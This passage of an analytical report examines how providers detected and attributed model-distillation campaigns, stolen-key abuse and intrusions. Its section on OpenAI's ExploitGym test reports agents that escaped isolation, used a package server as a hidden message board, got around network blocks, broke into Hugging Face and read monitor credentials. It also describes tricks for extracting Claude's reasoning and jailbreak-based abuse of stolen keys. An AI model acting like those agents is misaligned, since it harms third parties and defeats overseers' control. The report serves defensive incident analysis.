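Other companies left more specific traces. Alibaba's program added the same instruction to every request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning between special tags before answering. A provider can search for this signature until the copier changes the wording. Another company, which Anthropic does not name, sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different trick for extracting reasoning, and then used the successful tricks in a larger campaign. A burst of varied, mostly unsuccessful attempts could serve as an early warning, like the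 test requests that thieves send with a stolen key.

Moonshot and DeepSeek also exploited the way Claude protects its reasoning. The service returns a coded reference instead of the full text of the reasoning, and a program sends this reference back when it continues the conversation. The two companies saved these references, opened new sessions and persuaded Claude to turn them back into the text. A reference sent in a different session from the one that produced it would be a much more specific warning sign than an unusual number of requests. Anthropic has since restricted how new API accounts can change the messages that come before Claude's reasoning.

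### From a group of accounts to a company's name

Group signals show that accounts belong together, but investigators need other evidence to identify who is using them. Anthropic lists matching network addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same actors. It expressed high confidence in all three of its February attributions.

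The metadata is potentially the strongest of these kinds of evidence, since it led to individual researchers at DeepSeek and matched the profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. But Anthropic doesn't say which fields it used. A login that appears throughout the campaign would be strong evidence, while a name or work address in the metadata of one request would be weak evidence about thousands of others, particularly on a shared proxy.

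Even a perfect match shows only that an employee was involved. A small group could conceivably have carried out DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges without the company's approval. That is much less plausible for the 13 million exchanges attributed to MiniMax, because somebody had to pay for them and store the answers.

Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running and compared its timing with MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, the operators redirected nearly half of their traffic to it within 24 hours. This shows that they could redirect thousands of requests quickly, as one would expect if a central program controlled them. The switch is weaker evidence of who they were, because many legitimate customers also move to a new model on the first day, and another competitor would have had the same reason to switch.

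The September attributions seem to rely more on what people typed. Anthropic reports that Zhipu's employees moved to an older Claude model because they thought its safeguards were weaker, and that Alibaba's staff used Claude to develop internal software for training models. This information probably comes from the conversations, and the activity it describes is hard to attribute to an unrelated proxy customer.

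Anthropic's claim that MiniMax runs its own proxy through a shell company has less published support. The proxy sells only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not Chinese ones, and Anthropic concludes from this that MiniMax created it to collect exchanges. But customers can buy Chinese models without a proxy, so any reseller might offer the same selection. Anthropic also says the shell company has no obvious links to MiniMax, but doesn't explain how it found the hidden ones.

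### What Google, OpenAI and the US agencies reported

Other accounts make it more likely that such copying is widespread, though they confirm few of Anthropic's details. Google Threat Intelligence Group published its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* on 12 February 2026. TechInformed's *Google disrupts Gemini model extraction attempts* reports that, in one case, Google found more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make its Gemini model reveal its reasoning. That is less than 1% of the traffic in Anthropic's February cases.

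Google's summary of its February report, *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* (2026), attributes the extraction attempts to private companies "all over the world" and does not single out China. Yet in written testimony to a House committee that April, Yusuf Mahmood listed Google among the companies that had accused Chinese firms of distillation attacks, and he included the February report among his sources.

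OpenAI wrote to the House Select Committee on China on the same day as Google's report, saying it had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees develop ways around its restrictions, using third-party routers that hid where requests came from (The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*). It also said that DeepSeek employees had written programs to collect outputs for distillation. Microsoft's security researchers had noticed people with alleged links to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024, according to Just Security. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe DeepSeek staff working through intermediaries, so each company's account gives the other some support.

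On 6 April OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company announced that they would share information about such campaigns through the Frontier Model Forum (FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026)). This could help them detect a copier who sends a modest number of requests to each provider. It will also make later reports by the three companies less independent of one another.

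The advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI followed on 8 September. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and puts the total at billions of tokens across millions of exchanges since late 2024. Anthropic's report of 10 September includes all of these companies except StepFun, and adds Xiaomi and SenseTime.

The agencies describe operators who switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one, and who share premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The operators also test the answers to find out whether a provider is deliberately making them worse. This testing could undermine the agencies' recommendation to subtly alter answers for suspected copiers.

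Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek copied other models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, and that R1 came out in early 2025. But their list of copied models includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the dates they give would still be wrong. They also list GPT-oss-20b among the models Moonshot copied, although anyone can download that model from OpenAI for free and use it without unauthorised access.

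The advisory also says that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, then a new and closely protected model. Anthropic wrote that only one of its distillation cases involved a model of that class, and it describes an attempt by Zhipu, which gave up because of the safeguards. The agencies may have had information that Anthropic lacked. These discrepancies are a reason not to rely on the advisory for details of any one company's conduct, though they do not show that the campaigns were invented.

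### How far the published evidence can be checked

None of these reports gives a false positive rate for its attributions. Even if a provider's classifiers had a known false positive rate, that would not show how often the provider accuses the wrong company. Anthropic also does not say how many suspicious groups it investigated and cleared. The public has summary figures, descriptions of methods and a few sample prompts, but no anonymised list of accounts, with times and the links between them, that an outside statistician could test.

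Mistakes about individual accounts would affect the totals more than the main finding. If half of the traffic attributed to MiniMax came from other customers of the same proxies, more than 6 million exchanges would remain. A mistake in the metadata that links a whole group to a company would be much more serious, and Anthropic describes that evidence in the least detail.

The figures for Alibaba show how uncertain the totals can be. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in a June letter to US senators, accused the company of nearly 29 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts between April and June. The September report counts more than 151 million between May and July. Even at the busiest day's rate, the difference of about 122 million exchanges would take 41 days. The campaign may have grown rapidly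 after the period in the letter, or Anthropic may have traced more accounts to Alibaba, but Anthropic does not reconcile the figures.

The accusers also have an interest in the subject, since they compete with the firms they accuse. Anthropic already supported restrictions on chip exports to China and used its February account to argue for them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* reports that the company sent its June letter to the two leading members of the Senate Banking Committee before a hearing on AI. OpenAI also addressed its claims to a congressional committee.

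Anthropic's commercial interests could also discourage it from disclosing copying, however. It was planning to sell shares to the public, and Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asks how well it can defend its lead against Chinese rivals. Anthropic had little to gain by admitting that a competitor obtained 151 million answers. Its interests are therefore a stronger reason to doubt its choice of cases and its policy conclusions than to doubt that the traffic existed.

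### Replies from the accused and from China

The companies have said little in public. DeepSeek did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about OpenAI's letter. None of the three companies in Anthropic's February account had responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared, and Alibaba had not replied to the Chinese newspaper Global Times a day after the June accusation became public. Their silence is not an admission, because a company facing possible sanctions or lawsuits has good reason to say nothing and cannot easily rebut records it has not seen.

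Chinese officials reject the accusations. In April a White House memo accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to copy American models. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. After the September advisory, China's Commerce Ministry said the American charges had no basis in fact or law, as reported in Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

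Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime. Tian called distillation a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back China's progress. His comments are about motives and distillation in general, and don't establish who controlled the accounts.

Huxiu's *中国大模型创始人在政治上很愚蠢* (2026) argues that Anthropic uses the label "distillation attack" for three different things: breaking a contract by training on a model's answers, opening accounts under false identities, and secretly forwarding users' requests. The Chinese commentary, which also criticises the founders of the accused companies as politically naive, adds that such evidence can damage a company once it reaches Congress, even if no court has tested it.

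Separating the three charges also helps in judging the evidence. A provider can show from its own sign-up records that a customer used a false identity. To show that a company forwarded its users' requests, the provider needs to match those requests to the company's service, and users or an outside tester could help with this. Training happens inside the accused company, where the provider cannot observe it, so the training charge depends most on inference.

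### How much the copying helped

The NSA, CISA and FBI make the strongest claim. They infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the accused companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". Anthropic is slightly more cautious and writes that the companies' advances depend "in significant part" on American models. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, as saying only that theft through distillation is part of the reason for the rapid progress of Chinese models.

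None of the disclosures measured the effect of the copying, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that they do not quantify the role of distillation in China's AI sector. The number of exchanges is a poor measure of what a copying model gained, because the gain also depends on what that model could already do, as in Khilar's experiments. Not every exchange supplied new knowledge, either. Most of the more than 3 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu over ten days in June were used to clean up material that Zhipu had already collected.

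Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can bring large improvements with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. That makes a substantial benefit plausible, but it doesn't show how much any particular Chinese model gained. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who wrote the April memo, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as providers get better at detecting and preventing the copying (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)).

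ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, could serve as a comparison because, according to Huxiu, it forbade distillation after its experience with American regulators. Neither the agencies nor Anthropic name it. If its models kept pace with those of the accused companies, copying would seem less essential, although ByteDance also has far more money and data than most of them. A more direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with the copied answers and once without, but only the accused companies have what they would need to do this.

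## Case reports: intrusions noticed late or by outsiders

The providers in the previous section found the copying in their own traffic, but other intruders have kept their access for days or months while nobody responded to the alarms. Some owners learned of the intrusion only with outside help.

### Two accounts of one detection

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test left their isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. Whether anyone committed a crime is unclear. Schneier (2026) asked why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI under the CFAA in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. But the CFAA's broadest offence requires intentional access, and OpenAI describes the models' actions as unintended. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive later said he believed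 OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Hugging Face reconstructed 17,613 of the intruders' actions, according to its online replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*. The daily counts below, from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, add up to the same total.

| Day (July 2026) | Recovered actions | Main activity |
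|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 | 3,779 | Preparation outside Hugging Face |
| Friday 10 | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| Saturday 11 | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's servers |
| Sunday 12 | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| Monday 13 | 1,130 | Copying data and cleaning up |

OpenAI's technical report dates the first leak of data from a Hugging Face server to 04:38 UTC on the Saturday. The last recovered action came at 14:14 on the Monday, after Hugging Face's security team had cut off network access. The intruders were therefore inside for about 58 hours.

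Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that a language model sorted security telemetry to separate real signals from daily noise, and that correlating those signals revealed the break-in. According to noze's summary of Hugging Face's fuller report of 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), several layers of the security system raised signals during the attack, but Hugging Face did not connect them or give the alerts a high enough priority. Evron, in *Lessons Learned from the Hugging Face Security Team*, noted the same problem with priorities after hosting a briefing by the team.

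The two accounts are compatible if the correlation worked but came late. The July 16 disclosure explains how Hugging Face eventually noticed the intruders, and the later report explains why it didn't notice them sooner. The disclosure doesn't give the time of the decisive alarm, so 58 hours is an upper limit on the delay. The later report deserves somewhat more weight on this point, because Hugging Face had investigated for longer by then and had little to gain by admitting the failure.

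The weekend may also have mattered, since about two thirds of the recovered actions fell on the Saturday and Sunday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. According to OpenAI, the intruders went from running code in one program to administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours, so an alert left unread until Monday morning would have come much too late.

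### Weak signals and how to join them

The scoring method from the section on working systems shows why it matters to combine alerts. Suppose five sensors watch a group of servers. Each raises a minor alert on 5% of harmless days and on 60% of days with an intrusion, and one day in 10,000 has an intrusion. One alert adds log₁₀(0.60 / 0.05), or 1.08 points, to the starting score of −4. The probability of an intrusion is then about 0.1%, so a low priority is reasonable. If all five sensors raise alerts on the same day and their false alarms are independent, the score is 1.4 and the probability is 96%. A system that ranks each alert separately would still give all five a low priority.

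Real alerts overlap more than this, since a faulty software update can set off several sensors at once. The number of alerts was a further difficulty at Hugging Face. In a passage of the report quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company explains that the intruders' successful path was hidden among thousands of failed actions. Rob Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the attack for the Cloud Security Alliance, wrote for the security training organisation SANS that the individual probes fell below the thresholds for escalation.

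The failures could have helped a detector that counted them together. At most 12,699 of the recovered actions took place while the intruders were inside, or about 220 an hour. OpenAI found that its agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing programs. If the actions were spread evenly, that would be only about five an hour per program, which might look normal. The combined total would be easier to notice, just as pooling linked accounts makes a copying campaign easier to detect.

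Some of the activity also resembled ordinary use. Evron noted that legitimate work by AI agents on the platform looks much like an attack. The intruders passed their commands through public web services, including Hugging Face's own public datasets. noze points out that such addresses have excellent reputations, so an alarm for suspicious addresses would not go off. The intruders also encrypted much of what they sent, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen passwords and keys. Investigators found the rest after working out the encryption.

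Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* concludes that companies can see too little of what agents do. This seems doubtful for Hugging Face, because its sensors did raise signals. More telemetry without better ranking of signals would probably have given the analysts more noise.

Lee and the security leaders at Evron's briefing favoured decoys instead. An intruder that tries nearly every key it finds is likely to try a planted one, and, as with any honeypot, the alert would not need to be correlated with other events. But they proposed this after the event, and nobody has shown that decoys would have caught these agents sooner.

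### Investigating with models that refused

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack logs with leading commercial models. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, and the filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Noze and Evron identified the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, and Fortune (2026) also identified them as Anthropic's. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own servers, which also kept the stolen passwords in the logs within the company. Hugging Face reported that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

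The refusals came after the alarm, so they did not delay detection, but they could have delayed finding out how far the intruders had got, which determines what a company must shut down. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test a model for this purpose before they need it.

The reconstruction also relied on evidence that most victims, with only their own telemetry, would not have. During the response, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' own logs from an outside server that the intruders had used as a base, and investigators matched these with the company's records.

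Accounts of the attack differ on when the agents first ran commands as administrator on the outside server. According to noze, they were doing so from 04:01 UTC on 9 July, but OpenAI's timeline puts the first such access at 11:34. The agents' traces contained invented results and code from the test they were taking. According to Lee, investigators could not distinguish scattered pieces of that code from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. Hugging Face therefore rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure instead of checking every trace.

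### The alerts at OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem before Hugging Face did. The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. The agents had no direct internet connection and got approved software from an internal package server. In May, agents in other training runs had begun leaving each other messages on that server. Around 26 May an OpenAI team saw some of this activity, along with forbidden internet access. OpenAI has found no evidence that the internet access in May was connected to the attack on Hugging Face, but the team had seen the same kinds of behaviour eight weeks before the company discovered its role.

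On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected a port sweep, in which a program contacts many points on a network to see which services respond. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the package server both as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

They had identified the source correctly. But agents had taken administrator rights on the package server the evening before, and OpenAI reports finding evidence of this only in July. A likely reason for the mild response is that a hacking test is a standard innocent explanation for a port sweep. It explained who was probing the network, but not whether the probing stayed within the limits of the test.

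Late on 4 July the package server failed under the agents' traffic, which was followed by an alert. On 5 July, nine days after the takeover, responders working on the recovery found an unauthorised administrator account and scripts that could run commands. They took the server offline, revoked credentials, closed the known weaknesses and reported the flaw to the software's maker.

Tests resumed on 7 July, and at 00:06 UTC on 8 July agents reached the public internet through the rebuilt server. OpenAI had repaired the server thoroughly, but had apparently not treated the agents as an intruder that would look for another way through. It acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although the responders of 27 June had already described it.

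OpenAI's timeline lists no alert between 8 and 18 July, when its agents were attacking Hugging Face. On 9 July its network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, shortly before the agent found a way around them. A block like this could have served as a warning. OpenAI is now adding alerts for both failed and successful attempts to get around its network restrictions.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, the monitoring tool flagged unusual requests about identities and permissions on OpenAI's internal systems. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the test at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. An intruder with such credentials might be able to disable the tool or read its alerts.

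This alarm came from a new break-in at OpenAI. Some of the agents involved ran on a different model and reused key material that the earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI's sensors had not detected the attack on Hugging Face, and the company discovered its own role only because it was investigating something else.

All three alerts came on a weekend, as did most of the activity at Hugging Face. OpenAI does not blame weekend staffing, and three dates are too few to show that staffing mattered.

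### The matching credentials

When Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, it did not know whose model had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer, to ask whether the intruders had reached any of OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this first contact to 16 July instead.

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account that the agents had used, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them during its own incident response. It had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package server. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

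The two matching credentials were weaker evidence than the storage account and the server name, which are much harder to explain by coincidence, particularly together. The agents had found some Hugging Face credentials on public websites, where other thieves could have found them too. OpenAI did not specify which two matched, and wrote only that the match made a common cause possible.

OpenAI made the connection nine days after its agents first entered Hugging Face's servers, and four days after Hugging Face publicly described the attack. The disclosure had mentioned an autonomous system that appeared to be built on software for security research. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had rebuilt a server because agents in a hacking test had taken it over. Searching that server's outgoing requests for Hugging Face addresses could have connected the two incidents on 17 July. The search would probably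 have been quick, but someone would first have had to suspect the company's own test.

Outsiders have checked only part of this history. Staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying how the models had behaved. Their review covered 26 June to 13 July, mostly the last week, and left out the training incidents in May and the later break-in at OpenAI (Redwood Research, 2026). The public account of the 19 July alert therefore depends mainly on OpenAI.

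### What an earlier alarm would have changed

OpenAI has since expanded a monitor that reads the models' written reasoning as well as their actions. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, because OpenAI found that the models often reasoned explicitly about cheating. But OpenAI made this claim after studying the attack closely, and it gives no false positive rate.

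An earlier alert might not have stopped the attack either. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, and responders found its source, but the test continued. OpenAI's new procedure may therefore matter more than its new monitor. OpenAI now expects on-call teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

The earlier rule for choosing a response supports this. If pausing a test wastes $50,000 of computing time and letting an intruder continue would cause $5 million of damage, pausing is worthwhile when the probability of real trouble exceeds about 1%. On-call staff who wait until they are fairly sure would be using far too high a threshold. A company cannot use such a low threshold for customers, because pausing an honest customer's service costs much more than pausing an internal test.

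### Access through a supplier

Much less is public about the April 2026 case of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. Unauthorised users reportedly had access to it through a supplier's environment from the day of its launch until journalists reported the intrusion. If so, neither Anthropic's monitoring nor the supplier's had ended the access before the press learned of it.

This route divides the evidence between two companies. The provider's logs may show only that an approved supplier sent requests with valid credentials. The supplier's logs may show which person logged in, but the supplier may not know which requests the provider would consider unusual. A baseline is also hard to set on launch day, because nobody has used the model before. The provider could still compare the supplier's use with the work the supplier had agreed to do, and require the supplier to pass on each user's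 identity. The press reports alone do not establish which of these records was missing, or whether someone had them and did not examine them.

### An insider whose uploads stayed in the logs

Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI supercomputers. According to the federal indictment of March 2024, he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. Ding was allowed to open the material for his job, so prosecutors charged him with stealing trade secrets, and later also with economic espionage, rather than with unauthorised access to a computer.

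He pasted text from Google's files into a note-taking program on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those. This would have made the copies hard to detect for a system that looked for the original documents leaving the network. But Google's network logs recorded the uploads, and Google later used those records to reconstruct what he had done. Comparing how much he uploaded to personal accounts with how much engineers in similar jobs did might have flagged him, although the indictment doesn't show how unusual his volume was.

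In December 2023, Google noticed that Ding had uploaded more files to another personal account. He told an investigator that he wanted them as evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted his copies. He did not mention the earlier uploads. At the end of the month, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a new AI company. It then suspended his access, searched his past network activity and found the year of uploads.

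Three weeks passed between his signed statement and that search. The suspect had given the investigator an innocent explanation, which the investigator could have tested by looking for earlier uploads in the same logs.

Google also found surveillance video of a colleague scanning Ding's badge at an office entrance in December. The scan made it appear that Ding was at work while he was in China. Entry records show where a badge was used, but a second record, such as the location of the employee's logins, is needed to show who used it.

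In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets.

### Comparing the delays

The delays below run from the first known unauthorised act to the time when the organisation recognised it.

| Case | Delay | What led to the discovery | Main cause of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Up to 58 hours | Correlated alerts | Alerts ranked too low and joined late |
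| Takeover of OpenAI's package server | Nine days | A server failure | An alert judged harmless |
| OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face attack | Nine days | An alarm about a different break-in, then matching records | No alarm during the attack, and a missed link afterwards |
| Claude Mythos Preview | From launch until press reports in April 2026 | Journalists, reportedly | Not established |
| Ding's uploads | About 19 months | News of his company | Nobody searched the logs, even after an alarm |

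Missing sensors explain only part of these delays. They best explain OpenAI's silence from 8 to 18 July, though even then its controls had refused a connection. In the other cases with a known cause, the organisation had recorded relevant activity, but someone either gave it too little weight or did not connect it with what the organisation already knew. More sensors would do little to fix that. A rule requiring a search of a person's or program's earlier activity after every confirmed policy violation would have helped with Ding in December 2023, and probably with OpenAI on 27 June.

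The same delay in detection can allow very different amounts of harm. Ding took a year to upload his files, so even a monthly review might have stopped him before he had taken most of them. The agents at Hugging Face gained control of several groups of servers in less than a day, so a daily review would have been too slow.

These cases are also a biased sample, because an intrusion can appear in a table like this only if somebody discovered it and made it public. Intrusions that were never noticed have no measured delay, so the typical time between access and discovery could be longer than in the known cases.

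## Inferring what an intruder wants

Knowing what an intruder wanted helps investigators decide where to look next. Replacing a stolen key and checking the bill may be enough if the thief took it to sell access, but if the thief wanted training data, the company has to search months of storage records. Telemetry doesn't record motives, so investigators infer them from behaviour and occasionally from what intruders tell other people.

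### What each motive predicts

The known cases suggest six main motives. Each predicts somewhat different behaviour:

| Motive | Targets | Timing | Volume | Persistence | Likely left untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free use | One or two good models | The thief's own waking hours | Low | Until the key stops working | Files, permissions |
| Resale | Many models, especially expensive ones | All hours, following the customers | High and usually varied | Constant replacement of lost keys | The owner's files |
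| Copying a model | The newest model, a few abilities | Set by a program, with jumps when a new model appears | Very high and narrow | Weeks or months, over many accounts | The owner's files and settings |
| Stealing data | Storage, training data, weights, logs | A search, then transfers | Few queries, many bytes | Often ends after the transfer | Most model functions |
| Sabotage | Training data, weights, backups | Before a release or after a quarrel | Few actions, mostly changes and deletions | One blow, or a long hidden presence | Anything that would only cost money |
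| Curiosity | Unreleased or restricted models | Soon after news of the model | Low and varied | Until the novelty fades | Anything likely to attract attention |

These predictions are based on what each kind of intruder needs, and nobody has measured how often they are correct. Cryptocurrency miners, who want a server's processors more than its models, would need a separate row in the table.

A single action can rule out some of the goals in the table. According to AWS's *Resource Hijacking*, intruders sometimes ask Amazon to raise the number of Bedrock requests the account may make per minute. Someone who wants help with homework doesn't need a higher limit, but someone reselling access or copying the model does.

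The actions an intruder doesn't take are also evidence of what they want, if the logs would have recorded those actions. Suppose 90% of data thieves, but only 10% of other intruders, open a stored file within three days of getting access. If an intruder has opened none by then, the odds of data theft fall to a ninth of what they were (0.10 / 0.90). In this example, the owner must have turned on logging of file reads.

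### Putting numbers on the motives

Bayes' rule works for motives as it does for theft:

P(motive | behaviour) = P(behaviour | motive) × P(motive) / Σ [P(behaviour | m) × P(m)]

P(motive) is the prior, the probability of the motive before anyone looks at the behaviour. P(behaviour | motive) is the likelihood, which is how often intruders with that motive behave this way. The sum runs over every motive m on the list.

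*Towards Type Agnostic Cyber Defense Agents* (2024) uses game theory to model what an attacker wants. It defines an attacker's "type" by their objective and treats the type as a random draw from a set of possible types. The prior is the probability distribution over that set.

In this example, someone uses a stolen key to send narrow, repetitive prompts. The numbers are invented, and the example omits data theft and curiosity for brevity.

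| Motive | Prior | Likelihood of narrow, repetitive prompts | Prior × likelihood | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resale | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.0300 | 31% |
| Personal use | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.0050 | 5% |
| Copying | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.0600 | 62% |
| Sabotage | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 3% |

The products add up to 0.0975, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. Copying rises from 10% to about 62%. The result depends heavily on the prior. If the prior for copying changes and the other three keep their proportions, the same prompts lead to these results:

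| Prior for copying | Copying afterwards | Resale afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 70% |
| 5% | 43% | 46% |
| 10% | 62% | 31% |
| 30% | 86% | 11% |

Two investigators who start with different priors could therefore infer different motives from the same logs, even if both calculate correctly. The best source for a prior would be the provider's own solved cases, sorted by how the intruder got in. The prior for copying should probably be low if the intruder used a key leaked on GitHub, and higher if they opened an account under a false name from a country where the provider doesn't sell.

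The likelihoods are just as uncertain. If resellers send narrow, repetitive prompts 20% of the time instead of 5%, the final probability is 32% for copying and 64% for resale.

Investigators can repeat the calculation as new behaviour appears, using each result as the next prior. *PsybORG+* (2024) does this after each action in a simulation, although it infers an attacker's cognitive bias rather than a motive.

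### What Permiso's decoy revealed

The security company Permiso had seen thieves use clients' stolen keys on Bedrock since February 2024. None of those clients had turned on prompt logging. In June, Permiso built a decoy account with logging turned on and left a key in a file on GitHub.

Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked* reports that within minutes strangers were trying the key on Bedrock and other services. For six weeks, visitors from twelve network operators tried to use Bedrock, some of them by listing models and requesting access to more. Then on 5 August one visitor's requests increased sharply, and over two days Permiso recorded more than 75,000 successful model calls. AWS blocked the use about 35 hours after the calls reached the thousands.

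Almost all the prompts were sexual role-play, some of it involving child abuse. They also contained jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to bypass a model's safety rules. Permiso concluded that the thief was running a role-play service for other people. The volume supports this, because 75,000 calls in two days is an average of one every 2.3 seconds, far too many for one person chatting.

The cost suggests why someone would steal access for such a service. Krebs on Security (2024) reports that the experiment produced a bill of $3,500, most of it from these calls. That is at most about 4.7 cents per call, so a user who sent 20 messages a day would cost up to $28 a month. A service that charged a few dollars a month could hardly pay for its own requests. Ian Ahl of Permiso described the business model as one in which subscribers pay the operator and the victim pays for the requests. The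 prompts don't show whether the users paid the operator anything.

Permiso did not identify the operator. Almost all the requests came from one IP address in Moldova, and it hosted no public service that offered further leads. Nearly every character name that Permiso looked up also appeared on Chub AI, a role-play site. Permiso called this link circumstantial, and Chub told Krebs on Security that it runs its own models on its own machines and takes no part in such attacks. Users of these sites create and share characters, so another service could easily offer the same ones.

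The case also shows a weakness in the worked example. The decoy received tens of thousands of prompts on one theme, many built on shared jailbreak templates, but they came from a service with many users, not from someone trying to copy the model. A reseller with a single product can send as narrow a range of prompts as a copying campaign. The likelihood of 0.05 for resale is probably too low for such services, and an investigator who could see only how repetitive the prompts were might have mistaken resale for copying.

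### Users, resellers and sanctions

In the same year, Sysdig studied the prompts it had recorded to infer intruders' motives. It concluded that these ranged from free personal use to selling access to people whom the providers had banned or who lived in sanctioned countries.

The best evidence for sanctions as a motive is a single Russian-language prompt. It contained material for a university project, a chatbot that would give students their timetables and grades. Sysdig used the names in the prompt to place the writer at a university in Russia, where Amazon had restricted its services after the invasion of Ukraine. Sysdig believed the request had passed through a bot outside Russia that used stolen credentials.

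That is good evidence that someone in a sanctioned country used the stolen access, but much weaker evidence about the thief's motive. The student may have been a customer of the bot who didn't know it ran on stolen keys. Sysdig saw many other prompts in Russian, but people write Russian in many countries. Of the roughly 4,800 prompts it examined after excluding role-play, 80% were in English and 10% in Korean.

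One of the intruders Sysdig describes asked a model to write a program to keep sending requests to Claude 3 Opus. The program runs up to five conversations at once, has Claude write both sides of each, and saves the results in a folder whose name begins "uncurated_raw_gens". It discards any conversation in which Claude refuses or mentions "AI" too often. Sysdig presents it as a tool for further abuse of Bedrock. Its design would also suit someone who wanted thousands of conversations without refusals to train a role-play model. In the request log, that person would look much like a busy role-play customer, despite collecting Claude's output to train another model.

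### Several motives behind one key

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people over stolen access to its Azure OpenAI service. An amended complaint in February 2025 named four of them, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* calls the group Storm-2139 and divides it into creators, providers and users. Creators wrote the tools for abusing the service. Providers adapted the tools and supplied them to users, often at several price levels. Users made forbidden images, many of them sexual images of celebrities. The group got in with Microsoft customers' credentials that had leaked onto public websites.

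If this account is right, the intruders had no single motive. The providers wanted money and the users wanted pictures, while the creators' motives are less clear. A log of one stolen key would contain the users' prompts, so an investigator could easily mistake the users' motive for the thief's.

Microsoft learned part of this through the lawsuit. A court let it seize a website that the group depended on, and members then discussed the case in channels that Microsoft was watching. Some suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame others. One sender described a proxy with more than 3,500 users and accused its operators of stealing keys. These messages support the claim that the group sold access, but the senders had reason to make others look worse. A court has also yet to test the allegations in the complaint.

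Where an account serves several people, it makes more sense to estimate each motive's share of the traffic than to pick one motive for the whole account. Suppose 60% of a copier's requests, but only 5% of other customers' requests, match a known template. If 16% of an account's requests match it, the copier's share q satisfies

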